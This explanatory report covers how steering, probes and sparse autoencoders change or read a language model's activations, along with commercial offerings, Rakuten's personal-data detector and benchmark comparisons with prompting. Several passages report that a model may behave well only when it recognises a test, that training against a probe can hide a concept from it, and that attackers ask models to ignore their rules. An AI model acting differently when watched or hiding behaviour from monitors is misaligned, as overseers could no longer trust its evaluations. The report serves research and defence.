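# Steering and Customising Commercial Language, Code and Reasoning Models Through Their Internal Representations

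## How a model can be changed from the inside

A large language model is a program that continues text one piece at a time. Training sets its weights, the billions of numbers that stay the same from one conversation to the next. While the model processes a text, it also computes a second set of numbers, its activations, which differ from text to text. Steering means changing how the model behaves by altering its activations while it runs, without changing its weights.

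Suppose a firm runs a customer-support assistant whose answers average 220 words, and it wants them to average 120. The firm is a deployer, an organisation that uses a model in its own product or service. It could ask for shorter answers in the prompt, or it could fine-tune the model, which means training it further on short answers so that the weights change. It could also steer the model by finding the pattern of activations that goes with short answers and strengthening it.

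### From one token to the next

Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When a customer types "My router keeps restarting", a transformer, the type of network behind almost all current language models, looks up each token in a table and fetches a vector, which is a list of numbers. This vector is the start of the token's residual stream, a running vector that each layer of the transformer reads and adds to. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) gives typical dimensions for a model built on Meta's LLaMA design, with 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers.

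Every layer adds to the vector twice. Its attention block compares the vector with those of earlier tokens, turns the comparison scores into weights that sum to one, and brings over a weighted mixture of information from those tokens. This is how something about "router" can reach the position of "restarting". The feed-forward block then works on the single position: it multiplies the vector by a matrix, puts each resulting number through a simple non-linear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write both steps as additions. Leaving out a rescaling step before each block, they come to this:

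h_mid = h + Attention(h, vectors of earlier tokens)

h_next = h_mid + FeedForward(h_mid)

After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. If there were only three candidates, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be 67, 24 and 9 per cent. The model draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the process until it draws a token that marks the end of the answer. The firm therefore has no single number it could reduce to lower the 220-word average, which results from a few hundred draws per answer.

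Steering is possible because each layer adds its output to the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this stream as a communication channel. It is the sum of the original token vector and everything earlier layers have written, and it does no processing of its own. Whatever a layer writes stays there unless a later layer deletes it, so a vector added from outside at layer 15 also travels on to layer 16 and beyond. Its effect on the answer is harder to predict because the later layers contain non-linear functions, and doubling the vector may not double the effect.

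### Why a concept may correspond to a direction

A list of 4,096 numbers is also a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and such a space has directions. The blog Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with an imaginary network of three neurons. If the network's activations average [0.8, 0, 0.35] over many texts about cats, the line from zero to that point is a candidate for the "cat direction". Activations close to that line suggest that a text is about cats.

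Researchers call the general claim the linear representation hypothesis. The weak version is that networks represent some concepts as directions, and the strong version is that they represent all or nearly all concepts this way. Much of the early support came from word vectors, where "king" minus "queen" roughly equalled "man" minus "woman". But one well-known set of word vectors solved 75 per cent of such analogies in the original test and fewer than 30 per cent in a larger one, according to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026).

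For language models, much of the evidence comes from probes, which are small classifiers that use a model's activations to predict whether a concept or behaviour is present. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies the activations by a list of learned weights, adds a constant and checks whether the total passes a threshold. The survey's most instructive case is a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to distinguish black pieces from white ones were only 62 to 75 per cent accurate. When the researchers kept the same model and game but redefined the concept as "my piece" or "your piece", accuracy rose to 99 per cent.

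Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about a direction holds only for a particular model, location in that model, concept and dataset. They also point out that a successful probe shows that a concept can be read from the activations, but not that the model uses that information to produce its answer. Testing whether it does requires changing the activations and observing the output.

The hypothesis has known exceptions. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that several models arrange the days of the week in a circle, in calendar order, and the months in another. No single direction captures a circle. Their interventions on the circles also gave evidence that two of the models use them for sums such as "two days after Monday".

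Researchers still dispute what the exception means for steering. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues moved a model's activations from one weekday to another. When they moved along a straight line, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours, and unrelated words sometimes became more likely halfway. When they moved along the fitted curve, probability shifted steadily from each day to the next. In *Spokes, not a Ring* (October 2026), Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim questioned whether the curve between the days means anything. They steered at an early layer and found that the output hardly changed near each weekday and changed abruptly in between, as if the model held seven separate states. Stating a clock time turned the activations by at most 6.3 degrees, whereas neighbouring days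 lie 44 to 60 degrees apart. Steering part of the way towards the next day barely moved the hour that the model predicted. The two results are partly compatible, because Wurgaft and colleagues steered close to the output, where Gupta and colleagues also saw smoother changes.

The firm would still have to establish whether brevity is a direction in its own model, at a particular layer, using its own support conversations. Steering does not require perfect linearity. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that directions can drift between layers or languages, but argues that an approximate fit is often enough for steering.

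### The basic operation

Steering in its simplest form is one addition:

h′ = h + αv

- h is the residual-stream vector at a chosen layer and token position, as the model computed it.
- v is the steering vector, a direction in activation space associated with the behaviour, with as many numbers as h.
- α is the steering strength, the number that multiplies v before the addition.
- h′ is the altered vector, which takes the place of h when the remaining layers run.

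*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) obtained v by running the model on two contrasting prompts, recording the activations at the same layer, and subtracting one set from the other. There are many other ways to find a vector. *VISPA* (2026), a method for steering models towards chosen human values, writes the same addition with explicit indices for the layer and token position, both of which the deployer has to choose. The vector is usually added at every token the model generates. A positive α amplifies the behaviour and a negative one suppresses it, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains for vectors that represent personality traits.

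In a made-up three-dimensional example, let h be (1.0, 0.5, −0.2), let v be a brevity direction (0.6, 0, 0.8), and let α be 2. Then h′ = h + αv = (2.2, 0.5, 1.4). The dot product of a vector with v, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products, measures how much brevity the vector contains. Here it rises from 0.44 to 2.44. If the firm's vector had pointed towards long answers, α would have to be negative to shorten them. The effect of a given α also depends on the length of v, since doubling v and halving α gives the same h′.

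The same arithmetic accounts for many side effects, which are changes in behaviours the steering was not meant to affect. Suppose a second direction u stands for friendliness. Adding αv shifts the reading along u by α times the dot product of u and v. If the two directions are at right angles, that product is zero and friendliness does not change, at least at that layer. If the product is −0.3 and α is 2, the friendliness reading falls by 0.6. Some overlap is unavoidable, because a space of 4,096 dimensions can hold only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, and models appear to represent far more concepts than that.

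*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to be cautious about treating steering as another form of prompting. Under its assumptions, the probability that a steered activation exactly equals one that some real prompt would produce is zero. Exact equality is a strict standard, and the theorem does not establish how far the steered state lies from ordinary ones. But it means that tests run with prompts on the unsteered model never cover the states in which the steered model will operate.

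### Features and sparse autoencoders

To make a steering vector from contrasting examples, someone first has to choose a behaviour. Another approach is to break the activations into parts and then work out what each part represents. Individual neurons make poor parts because models spread concepts over combinations of them. In Astral Codex Ten's illustration, neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". A feature is a pattern of activations that people can match to a concept, such as politeness or Python code.

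To find features, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, a research post of September 2024 from a company that specialises in interpreting models, sets out the standard version. With h again for the activations, the SAE encodes and then decodes:

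z = ReLU(Eh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

E and D are matrices, and b and c are constant vectors, all of which the SAE learns. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list z holds one value per feature, and it is much longer than h. Each column of D is the direction that belongs to one feature, so ĥ, the SAE's reconstruction of h, is a sum of feature directions weighted by z. Training minimises a loss with two parts:

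L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + β‖z‖₁

The reconstruction loss, on the left, is the squared distance between the original and the copy. The sparsity loss, on the right, adds up the sizes of all entries in z, which pushes most of them to zero, and β sets how much sparsity counts relative to accuracy. The procedure doesn't name the features, so Goodfire had Anthropic's model Claude look at texts on which a feature was active and propose a label.

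The copy is never perfect, so h = ĥ + ε, where ε is the part the SAE failed to capture. If an engineer simply put an edited copy back into the model, that part would be lost. Goodfire's method keeps it. Change z to z̃, for instance by raising one feature's value, decode, and add the old ε back:

h̃ = Dz̃ + c + ε

Subtracting the original h from h̃ leaves h̃ − h = D(z̃ − z). If only one feature changes, this difference is that feature's column of D multiplied by the size of the change, so the edit again has the form h + αv, with v taken from the SAE's dictionary. Keeping ε preserves whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct, but the edit then does not change any part of the behaviour that is represented in ε.

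Feature labels also need checking. Goodfire found that some features steered reliably while others that looked very similar had little or no effect, possibly because the model spreads a concept over several layers and the SAE covers only one. Suppressing a behaviour often meant turning down several near-duplicate features at once. Astral Codex Ten describes a wider disappointment in 2024 and 2025, when researchers found that a feature they had taken to mean "God" might respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text with no evident connection. The firm could reasonably start with a feature labelled "concise answers", but the label alone would not show that the feature controls length.

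### Reading, steering and training

Reading a model's internal representations does not change its behaviour. The firm could attach a probe to its assistant and log conversations where the customer seems to be losing patience. However, the probe's accuracy depends on the examples used to build it, and one built from complaints about billing may miss anger about a broken router.

Steering changes a model's activations only while the addition is applied, so setting α to zero restores the original model. The same direction can be used for both reading and steering, as the personality vectors in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* are. Anthropic did both with a single concept when it tested its model Claude Mythos. According to Astral Codex Ten, a probe indicated in 8 to 17 per cent of cases that the model was treating the situation as a test, and Anthropic then suppressed that concept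 to see how the model's behaviour would change.

Developers can also use internal representations during training, so that the change is stored in the weights and nothing needs to be added afterwards. The obvious method is to penalise the model whenever a probe detects an unwanted concept. However, if the concept helps the model score well on its training tasks, training may move it to a direction the probe does not detect. The model then keeps the behaviour without being penalised, and the developer can no longer rely on the probe to detect the concept.

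### Who can reach the activations

To steer a model, software has to interrupt the computation at some layer, replace the hidden state h with a modified version h′, and let the remaining layers run. An ordinary commercial interface doesn't allow this because it only accepts and returns text. A deployer's options therefore depend on where the model runs and who controls it.

A deployer can download the weights of an open-weight model, run it on their own, and read and alter activations at any layer, even if someone else trained the model. Goodfire, for example, trained an SAE on layer 19 of the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 and let visitors adjust features through a chat page. Someone who rents an open-weight model from a hosting company can read and alter activations only if the host provides access to them.

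Only the developer of a closed model can access its internal representations, as Anthropic can with Claude. Customers can steer these representations only if the developer provides a control for doing so. The hypothetical firm runs its assistant on an open-weight model on its own servers, so it can try to make the answers shorter by changing the representations directly. If it used a closed model without such a control, it would have to rely on the prompt or any fine-tuning service the developer sells.

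## What companies have offered and put into use

Companies have demonstrated steering to the public, sold it through an online service and used it to test their own models. The best-documented daily commercial use of a model's internal representations is at the Japanese company Rakuten, where a probe reads activations without changing them, so it is not steering. Most of the evidence on commercial use concerns one supplier, Goodfire, founded in San Francisco in 2024. Most of it also comes from Goodfire, through launch posts, a customer story and interviews with its staff, so Goodfire's cost and accuracy figures are claims by the company selling the product.

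### A one-day demonstration

In May 2024 Anthropic let the public chat for 24 hours with a steered version of its closed model Claude 3 Sonnet. Its researchers had found a feature that became active when the model read about the Golden Gate Bridge or saw a picture of it. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* (2024) reports that when they turned the feature up, the model recommended spending $10 on the toll to drive across the bridge and wrote a love story about a car that longed to cross it on a foggy day. Willison, an outside user, asked for names for a pet pelican, and the model's first suggestion was "Golden Gate" (Willison, *Golden Gate Claude*, 2024).

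Anthropic stressed that it had neither told the model to play a role nor trained it on extra text. The demonstration was good evidence that a feature can control behaviour in a large commercial model, but as a side effect, the bridge clearly intruded on answers to unrelated questions. Anthropic warned that the model might behave in unexpected or even jarring ways.

Visitors switched to the steered model by clicking a bridge icon. Anthropic had already chosen the feature and the strength, so companies could not buy a version steered for another purpose, such as giving shorter answers.

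### Steering as an online service

Goodfire set out to sell that kind of control to developers. When it announced its $7 million seed round in 2024, it said working on a model's internals could reduce the need for "expensive retraining or trial-and-error prompt engineering". Its first public release, in September 2024, was the chat page where visitors could adjust features of Llama 3.

The page also suggested which features to adjust. For a given token in the answer, Goodfire's software estimated how much a small increase in each feature would raise that token's logit relative to the average logit. It summed each feature's estimates over all token positions and listed the features with the highest totals. A visitor could raise a feature up to the largest value Goodfire had recorded for it, or lower it to the negative of that value.

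Goodfire then released Ember, a product for developers, on 23 December 2024. Ember was an API, a service that other companies' software could call over the internet. It ran Llama 3.1 8B and the larger Llama 3.3 70B on Goodfire's servers, so customers could alter activations without running a model themselves. Goodfire named Rakuten, Apollo Research and Haize Labs among the early users. It also gave "conciseness" as an example of a feature, the one the invented support firm would have wanted.

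Customers who didn't know which feature to use could type a short description of the behaviour they wanted, and Ember would choose the features and strengths. They could also make steering conditional. In Goodfire's example, the software turned up a refusal feature when it detected a pattern of activations typical of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. Goodfire claimed that this made the model much harder to jailbreak without affecting performance, speed or cost.

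Ember could also classify text. Goodfire used three features, including "business expansion", to build a simple decision tree that judged the sentiment of financial text with 75 per cent accuracy.

Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* shows that stronger steering can make a model's answers less accurate. Researchers asked the model about the Andromeda Galaxy while turning up a feature for talking like a pirate. A few pirate expressions appeared at a strength of 0.4, and the style changed completely at about 0.5. At 0.6 most facts were still right, but the galaxy's size was wrong. At 1 many facts were wrong, and the model gave measurements in nautical units such as knots. At 1.4 every factual claim was wrong, but Claude, which graded the answers for coherence and pirate style, still gave a high score.

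Goodfire did not know why steering made the model's answers less factually accurate. In a support assistant, fluent wrong answers would be worse than gibberish because customers can easily mistake them for correct ones.

Ember's customers could choose only from the features that Goodfire left in. The company removed harmful features and "dead" ones that never became active, which together made up about 30 per cent of the features in its SAE for the 8B model and 3.5 per cent in the one for the 70B model. Ember offered both steering and classification, but a single SAE was unlikely to be the best choice for both. Steering worked better with narrower, sparser SAEs from around the middle of the model, whereas classification was likely to benefit from broader SAEs nearer the beginning or end.

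### The end of the steering API

Investors continued to back Goodfire. SVDaily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025) describes Ember as the company's flagship platform and lists Anthropic among the investors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this kind of research "among the best bets" for making models understandable and steerable, but his company has a financial interest in Goodfire.

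Goodfire announced another $150 million in funding in February 2026, at a valuation of $1.25 billion. That month it also added a one-line notice to its older research posts stating that it had deprecated its SAE demo interface and API. Deprecating a product usually means advising customers to stop relying on it, and support may end. Goodfire gave no reason in the notice.

The closest thing to an explanation comes from a podcast interview that month, Latent Space's *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*. Myra Deng, Goodfire's head of product, said that steering through the first API "still fell short of black box techniques like prompting or fine tuning". She didn't give this as the reason for the deprecation, but it is strong evidence about the product because a head of product has a commercial reason to say the opposite. Her assessment also contrasts with the company's hope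 in 2024 that its tools would save customers from retraining and prompt engineering.

Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, said in another podcast, The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, that people who tried the Ember demo found a narrow "sweet spot" for steering strength. Weaker steering did nothing, and the model produced gibberish when steered more strongly. Balsam blames steering in a straight line between concepts that a model arranges on a curve, such as the weekdays, which gives the later layers activations unlike any they normally process. Goodfire now tries to steer along the curve. Gupta and colleagues' results for the weekdays make it doubtful that Balsam's explanation covers every failed attempt.

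Goodfire has continued to work on steering. In the Latent Space interview, its engineer Mark Bissell steered Kimi K2, an open-weight model with about a trillion weights, while it searched a large codebase for a bug. He strengthened a feature for Gen Z slang, and the model changed its tone but could still use its software tools. Bissell called the demonstration hastily built and fragile. He said the team had also found a feature for concision.

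Deng said that Goodfire wanted steering to be useful for more than style, but that an ability such as legal reasoning would require much more sophisticated interventions. The support firm's aim is more modest, since answer length is closer to style than to legal reasoning.

Developers can still steer without Goodfire's servers, but they must run the model and maintain the steering code themselves. Goodfire had already published the SAEs behind Ember (*Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*). Google DeepMind has released SAEs for its Gemma models, and the website Neuronpedia lets people browse features. One of the Latent Space hosts estimated that training a new SAE costs thousands of dollars.

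### A detector in daily use at Rakuten

Rakuten, which runs one of Japan's largest online shops, has an AI agent platform that sends some customer messages to outside model providers. Those messages can contain names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses. Rakuten wanted to remove this personal data before sending the messages, so it worked with Goodfire on a detector.

The detector had to miss as little as possible, run on every message and work in both English and Japanese. It also had to label individual tokens, because removing an address requires knowing where in the sentence it is. For privacy reasons, Goodfire could not train the detector on real customers' data, so it used messages generated by a language model.

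Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, a research post of October 2025 that Rakuten staff co-wrote, explains the design. A small "sidecar" model, Llama 3.1 8B, processes each message alongside the main model. The software takes the sidecar's activations h at the end of layer 12 and converts them into feature values with the encoder E of an SAE. A classifier then assigns a label p to the token:

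z = BatchTopK(Eh)

p = classifier(z)

BatchTopK replaces the ReLU used in a standard SAE, keeping the largest feature values and setting the others to zero. The SAE has 32,768 features, eight for each number in h. The classifier is a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, and it assigns one of five labels: "personal name", "address", "phone", "email" or "none".

The software never changes an activation. The main model, not the sidecar, writes the answer that the customer sees, so the detector would work even if the main model were closed. Steering could not be done through the sidecar, because adding a vector to the sidecar's activations would not change the main model's answer.

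Goodfire compared this SAE probe with probes trained directly on h and with DeBERTa, a smaller language model it had fine-tuned for the task. It tested all of them on both real Rakuten messages and synthetic ones. Its main measure was recall, the share of the personal data that a detector finds. A detector scores an exact match if it marks precisely the right tokens, and a partial match if it marks at least half of them. For example, marking six tokens of a ten-token address counts only as a partial match.

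The SAE probe lost less accuracy than the other probes when moved from synthetic to real messages, and it beat them on the real ones. However, the fine-tuned DeBERTa model equalled it on exact matches and did better on partial matches. Goodfire acknowledged that fine-tuning is better in some settings, but argued that a company can add more detectors to the same sidecar at little extra cost, whereas a fine-tuned model needs more training for each new task and may get worse at the old ones. A company that needs only one detector would gain little from this.

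In the post, the probe compares more favourably with language models that receive the task as a prompt. Its F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flagged items that are personal data, was 96 per cent. The same Llama model scored 51 per cent when Goodfire asked it to find the data. Larger models did about as well as the probe, but the probe was 10 times cheaper than GPT-5 Mini and 500 times cheaper than Claude Opus 4.1.

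Goodfire's marketing piece *How Rakuten secures reliable AI experiences for 44M+ monthly users* is less careful than the research post. It claims "best-in-class recall", leaves out the DeBERTa result, and puts the saving at 15 to 500 times, instead of the research post's 10 to 500.

Rakuten put the SAE probe into use. Its staff co-wrote the research post, so this claim comes from the customer as well as the seller. In February 2026, Deng told Latent Space that the probe was checking all of Rakuten's user queries every day.

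The result does not show that SAE features are generally better than raw activations for detection. It surprised Goodfire, because most earlier studies had found no such advantage. One exception was a code-generation project by another company, Tilde Research, which had little training data. Goodfire suggests several possible reasons for its result, including the large gap between synthetic and real messages and the amount of Japanese, which Llama 3.1 8B does not officially support. On English text alone, the SAE probe did not beat the probe on raw activations.

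Goodfire's other projects included detectors for harmful intent and for hallucinations (statements a model has made up). Deng later said that probes on raw activations did better than SAE probes in many of these projects. She attributed the Rakuten result largely to noisy training data, so a deployer with clean, well-labelled examples has reason to try the simpler raw-activation probe first.

### From steering controls to a research agent

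Goodfire's newer product, Silico, is for people who train or fine-tune models. It combines a workspace with an AI agent that plans experiments on a model, runs them and reports the results. According to Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software*, customers can use it to find what drives a model's predictions, check its internal representations for signs of undertraining, trace the causes of failures and change the model's behaviour. Goodfire at first gave access on request. The analyst firm Verdantix lists a downloadable macOS version for individual researchers and an enterprise version that runs on a customer's own infrastructure.

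The Cognitive Revolution gives the price as $1,000 per seat per month for enterprise customers, although its show notes also call it an individual subscription. The fee includes credits for five to ten automated experiments a week, or roughly $23 to $46 per experiment. Balsam said that Goodfire was not making significant money on individual subscriptions. Projects where Goodfire's engineers work with a customer can cost more than $1 million.

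The users Balsam named are technical companies and researchers. Baseten, which hosts models for other businesses, is studying how to shrink the store of intermediate results a model keeps for earlier tokens. Prime Intellect is automating post-training, when a developer shapes a model's behaviour after its initial training on text. Another user edited a model's weights to rescue a training run in which the model had started opening every answer with the same token. None of these projects involves steering a model that serves customers.

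Ember offered a control that the support firm could have applied to its assistant's answers immediately. With Silico, the firm would pay for experiments that might identify what makes the answers long, and it would still have to decide how to change the model and then deploy the new version.

Outside opinion of the underlying research is mixed. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* notes that attempts to use feature maps for practical tasks such as lie detection generally failed to outperform simpler methods. Deng's experience with probes suggests the same.

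In October 2026, Goodfire's Nick Cammarata claimed that most neurons in large language models represent one central concept each. If so, engineers might be able to work on single neurons and would depend less on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi judged this a solid contribution but "in some ways overstated", and warned against concluding that researchers will soon be able to explain models completely.

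### Steering in developers' own tests

Developers also steer models before release, as Anthropic did when it suppressed Claude Mythos's concept of being tested. An evaluator can run the same scenario with and without the concept suppressed and compare the results. If the model misbehaves more often when the concept is suppressed, its good behaviour in the ordinary run may have depended on recognising the test. But the evaluator also has to rule out the possibility that the change caused the difference by disturbing the model in some other way.

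Goodfire also worked with Haize Labs, which tests other developers' models, on using features to look for weaknesses. Goodfire expected that steering a model towards or away from particular features could bring out jailbreaks and hidden capabilities.

Steering doesn't have to work as well in a test as in a product. Clumsy wording is acceptable in a test, and the steering has to work only on the scenarios the evaluator has chosen, whereas a support assistant must give usable answers to every customer. Balsam made a similar distinction in his interview with The Cognitive Revolution, calling steering "great as causal proof" that researchers have found an important mechanism, but "cheating" as a solution.

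Balsam gave the example of asking language models whether someone who has had four drinks should drive home because everyone else has had eight. The models consistently and wrongly say yes. A Goodfire researcher traced the mistake to a single neuron whose activity rose with the number of drinks, but not steeply enough. Turning the neuron up corrected the answer and, according to Goodfire, affected nothing else. Balsam wants a model in which the neuron responds correctly without this adjustment, but he considers reorganising a model's internals in this way an unsolved problem.

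## Choosing between prompting, fine-tuning and steering

The support firm can try to shorten its answers with a prompt, fine-tuning or steering. A prompt changes only the model's input, fine-tuning changes its weights, and steering changes its internal activations as it runs. In the Latent Space interview, Goodfire's Mark Bissell compared fine-tuning to modifying the pipes and steering to modifying the water that flows through them.

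### What each tool requires

| | Prompting | Fine-tuning | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | A text interface | The weights, or a training service run by the developer | The activations, during every steered request |
| Examples | None, or a few in the prompt | Answers good enough to copy | Texts with and without the behaviour, or a labelled SAE feature |
| Labour | Writing and testing the wording | Preparing data, training, testing | Finding a vector, choosing layer and strength, adapting the serving software, testing |
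| What it can change | Anything the model can do on request; it can also supply facts | Habits, skills and knowledge | Tendencies the model already represents |
| Fine adjustment | Rewording | Usually another training run | Changing one number |
| Undoing it | Deleting the text | Going back to the old weights | Setting the strength to zero |
| Extra cost per request | Every added token | Little or none | One vector addition per token |

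LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a cheaper form of fine-tuning, freezes the model's original weights and trains a small set of additional ones, known as an adapter. A firm that keeps the adapter separate from the model can remove it almost as easily as a steering vector.

In practice, the difference in the kind of examples each method needs matters more. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) compares steering with fine-tuning on 11 tasks. The steering methods derive their vectors from labelled prompts, whereas the fine-tuning methods need complete answers for the model to imitate token by token. For steering, the support firm could sort old conversations into long and short ones, but for fine-tuning it would need short answers for the model to copy. The steering methods in the paper also used the complete answers to tune their strengths.

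There is little direct evidence comparing prompting, fine-tuning and steering. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) describes steering as a local and reversible way to adapt a model, but notes that researchers have mostly compared steering methods with one another or with prompts and rarely with fine-tuning.

### Goodfire's case for steering

Goodfire's *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering*, published in November 2024, a month before the company released Ember, presents steering as an addition to prompting. The developer still writes a careful system prompt (the standing instructions that come before every conversation) and turns to feature steering when better wording no longer helps.

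Goodfire's main argument was that prompts are discrete and features are continuous. A prompt can tell the model to be concise, but steering a feature lets the developer choose how concise. The post illustrates this with a chart of average answer length at different steering strengths. The support firm wants this kind of control over length. But a prompt can also ask for "about 120 words", though the firm would have to measure how closely the answers match that length. Steering strength also has a limited usable range, which Goodfire's technology chief later described as a narrow "sweet spot".

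The post also gives the example of a company with ten customer segments, each needing a different level of detail. Instead of maintaining ten prompts, the company could run one model and change the feature values for each customer. This would be convenient, but the company would still have to test ten configurations.

Goodfire called steering "effectively zero data, no-code fine-tuning". This is true for the customer only if someone else has already trained and labelled an SAE that contains the right feature. Goodfire also conceded that a developer who wants to give a model new knowledge should fine-tune it, because steering only draws on what the model already contains. For example, steering the support assistant with a politeness feature cannot give it the reset procedure for a router released last week.

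According to the same post, Goodfire's customers preferred improving their prompts and moving quickly to newer models over spending money on fine-tuning. That preference also counts against steering. Because a steering direction is specific to one model, as Lee and colleagues concluded, a customer would need a new one after every upgrade but could try an old prompt on the new model the same day.

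### AxBench

Two months later, researchers at Stanford published *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), the first large comparison of steering with prompting and fine-tuning. They gave a model ordinary instructions and used each method to work a chosen concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers. Each test used 500 concepts, taken from the labels of SAE features. They steered two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion weights, at two layers each.

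For each concept, the researchers collected 72 answers that contained it, written by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, and 72 ordinary answers from the Gemma model. The data cost less than $0.00006 per example, or under a cent per concept. For the prompting baseline, a language model wrote an instruction to include the concept, and the researchers placed this instruction before the user's request.

Another language model then judged each answer. It gave 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept (c), for following the instruction (i) and for fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

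S = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

An answer with 2, 2 and 1 points scores 1.5. One with 2, 2 and 0 scores 0, although its ordinary average would be 1.33, so gibberish scores 0 however often it mentions the bridge. The researchers tried 14 steering strengths per concept, using five instructions to pick the best one and five others to score it.

The table gives the scores averaged over the two layers of each model.

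| Method | How it works | 2B model | 9B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | An instruction written by a language model | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT | A trained edit to the activations of the prompt's tokens | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning | All weights trained (20 concepts only) | 0.68 | not run |
| LoRA | A trained adapter | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 | A vector trained to detect the concept and produce it | 0.57 | 0.52 |
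| Difference in means | Average activations with the concept minus those without | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| SAE | The direction of the matching feature | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Linear probe | The probe's weights used as a vector | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Prompting tied for first place on the smaller model and led only on the 9B model, which was much better at following instructions. Steering scores were almost the same on both models. Wu and colleagues class LoReFT as fine-tuning, but it edits activations and leaves the weights unchanged, so it counts as steering in the sense used here. By that definition, steering with an elaborate trained edit can match fine-tuning, but the simple vectors and SAE features that Goodfire was selling score far lower.

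SAEs also did poorly at detecting concepts in text. Using labelled examples to pick the feature that best detected each concept greatly improved detection but made steering slightly worse, so the firm shouldn't choose a brevity feature by how well it recognises short answers. With every method, stronger steering made the model worse at following its instructions.

AxBench tests whether a method can insert a topic into answers of at most 128 tokens, whereas the firm needs to shorten answers. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the feature labels lean towards individual words and miss more abstract ideas, which partly explains the poor SAE scores. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) adds that AxBench's concepts are often very narrow and that Wu and colleagues sampled the test instructions instead of designing them to test each concept. The results are strong evidence against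 treating SAE features as a general substitute for prompts, but weaker evidence about any one style.

### What later methods changed

*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which shares four authors with AxBench, soon improved on AxBench's steering results. It introduced RePS, which trains a vector on pairs of answers to the same instruction, one with the concept and one without. Adding the vector to the activations should make the answer with the concept more likely than the one without, and removing the vector's direction should make it less likely.

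Prompting scored higher than RePS vectors at three of the four test sites in the Gemma 2 models. The exception was one layer of the 2B model, where a RePS vector scored 0.76 and prompting scored 0.70. Prompting also scored higher on the larger Gemma 3 models, by 1.49 to 1.23 with 12 billion weights and by 1.55 to 1.27 with 27 billion. Training the vectors took some effort, as the researchers ran 72 tuning experiments for each method on the smaller models and 168 on the larger ones.

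RePS had a clearer advantage when users tried to override the deployer's instructions. The researchers trained vectors for 20 rules of the kind found in system prompts, then attacked the model with requests to ignore them. The steered 27B model scored 0.73 out of 2 for following the rules, compared with 0.28 with a system prompt before the user's message and 0.14 with one after it. Prompts were less effective against these attacks on larger models, which also followed the attacker's instructions more readily. When attackers instead filled the prompt with examples of rule-breaking, steering did about as well as a system prompt placed last. Without an attack, prompting was still better at keeping a concept out of the answers.

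*HyperSteer* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) came closer to matching prompting by generating a new vector for each request instead of using a fixed one. A second network, built from a shortened copy of the model, is trained to produce the vector from a description of the desired behaviour and the model's activations for the request. On the 9B model, this method scored 1.09 for descriptions used in training, against 1.08 for prompting, and 0.93 for new descriptions, against 1.09. When the network received only the description, its scores fell to 0.75 and 0.63. Much of the gain therefore came from generating a new vector each time, which requires running the second network on every request.

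Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, also improved SAE steering by labelling features differently. They compared when each feature was active with the tags that users had put on Stack Exchange posts. With these labels, SAE steering on the 9B model came close to AxBench's LoRA scores but remained behind prompting. Their method keeps only the 50 best matches between features and tags in each forum, so the result applies to topics for which the SAE has a good feature. A deployer who needs a particular behaviour may not find a good feature for it. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" to the model and consider it less useful in production than in research.

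The most direct attempt to catch up with prompting starts from what a prompt does inside the model. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, ran the same answers with and without a steering instruction and subtracted the activations. The instruction had a strong effect at some tokens and almost none at others, whereas ordinary steering pushes equally hard everywhere. They therefore trained a small function to set the strength at each token from the activations themselves:

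h′ = h + α · λ(h) · v, where λ(h) = ReLU(w · h + k)

The vector w and the constant k are learned, and λ is zero for tokens the method should not change. The researchers could limit training to answers in which the prompt had worked, so the method may outperform the prompt it imitates. Heyman and Vandeputte report that the method beat existing steering methods and compared favourably with prompting on AxBench and a test of personas.

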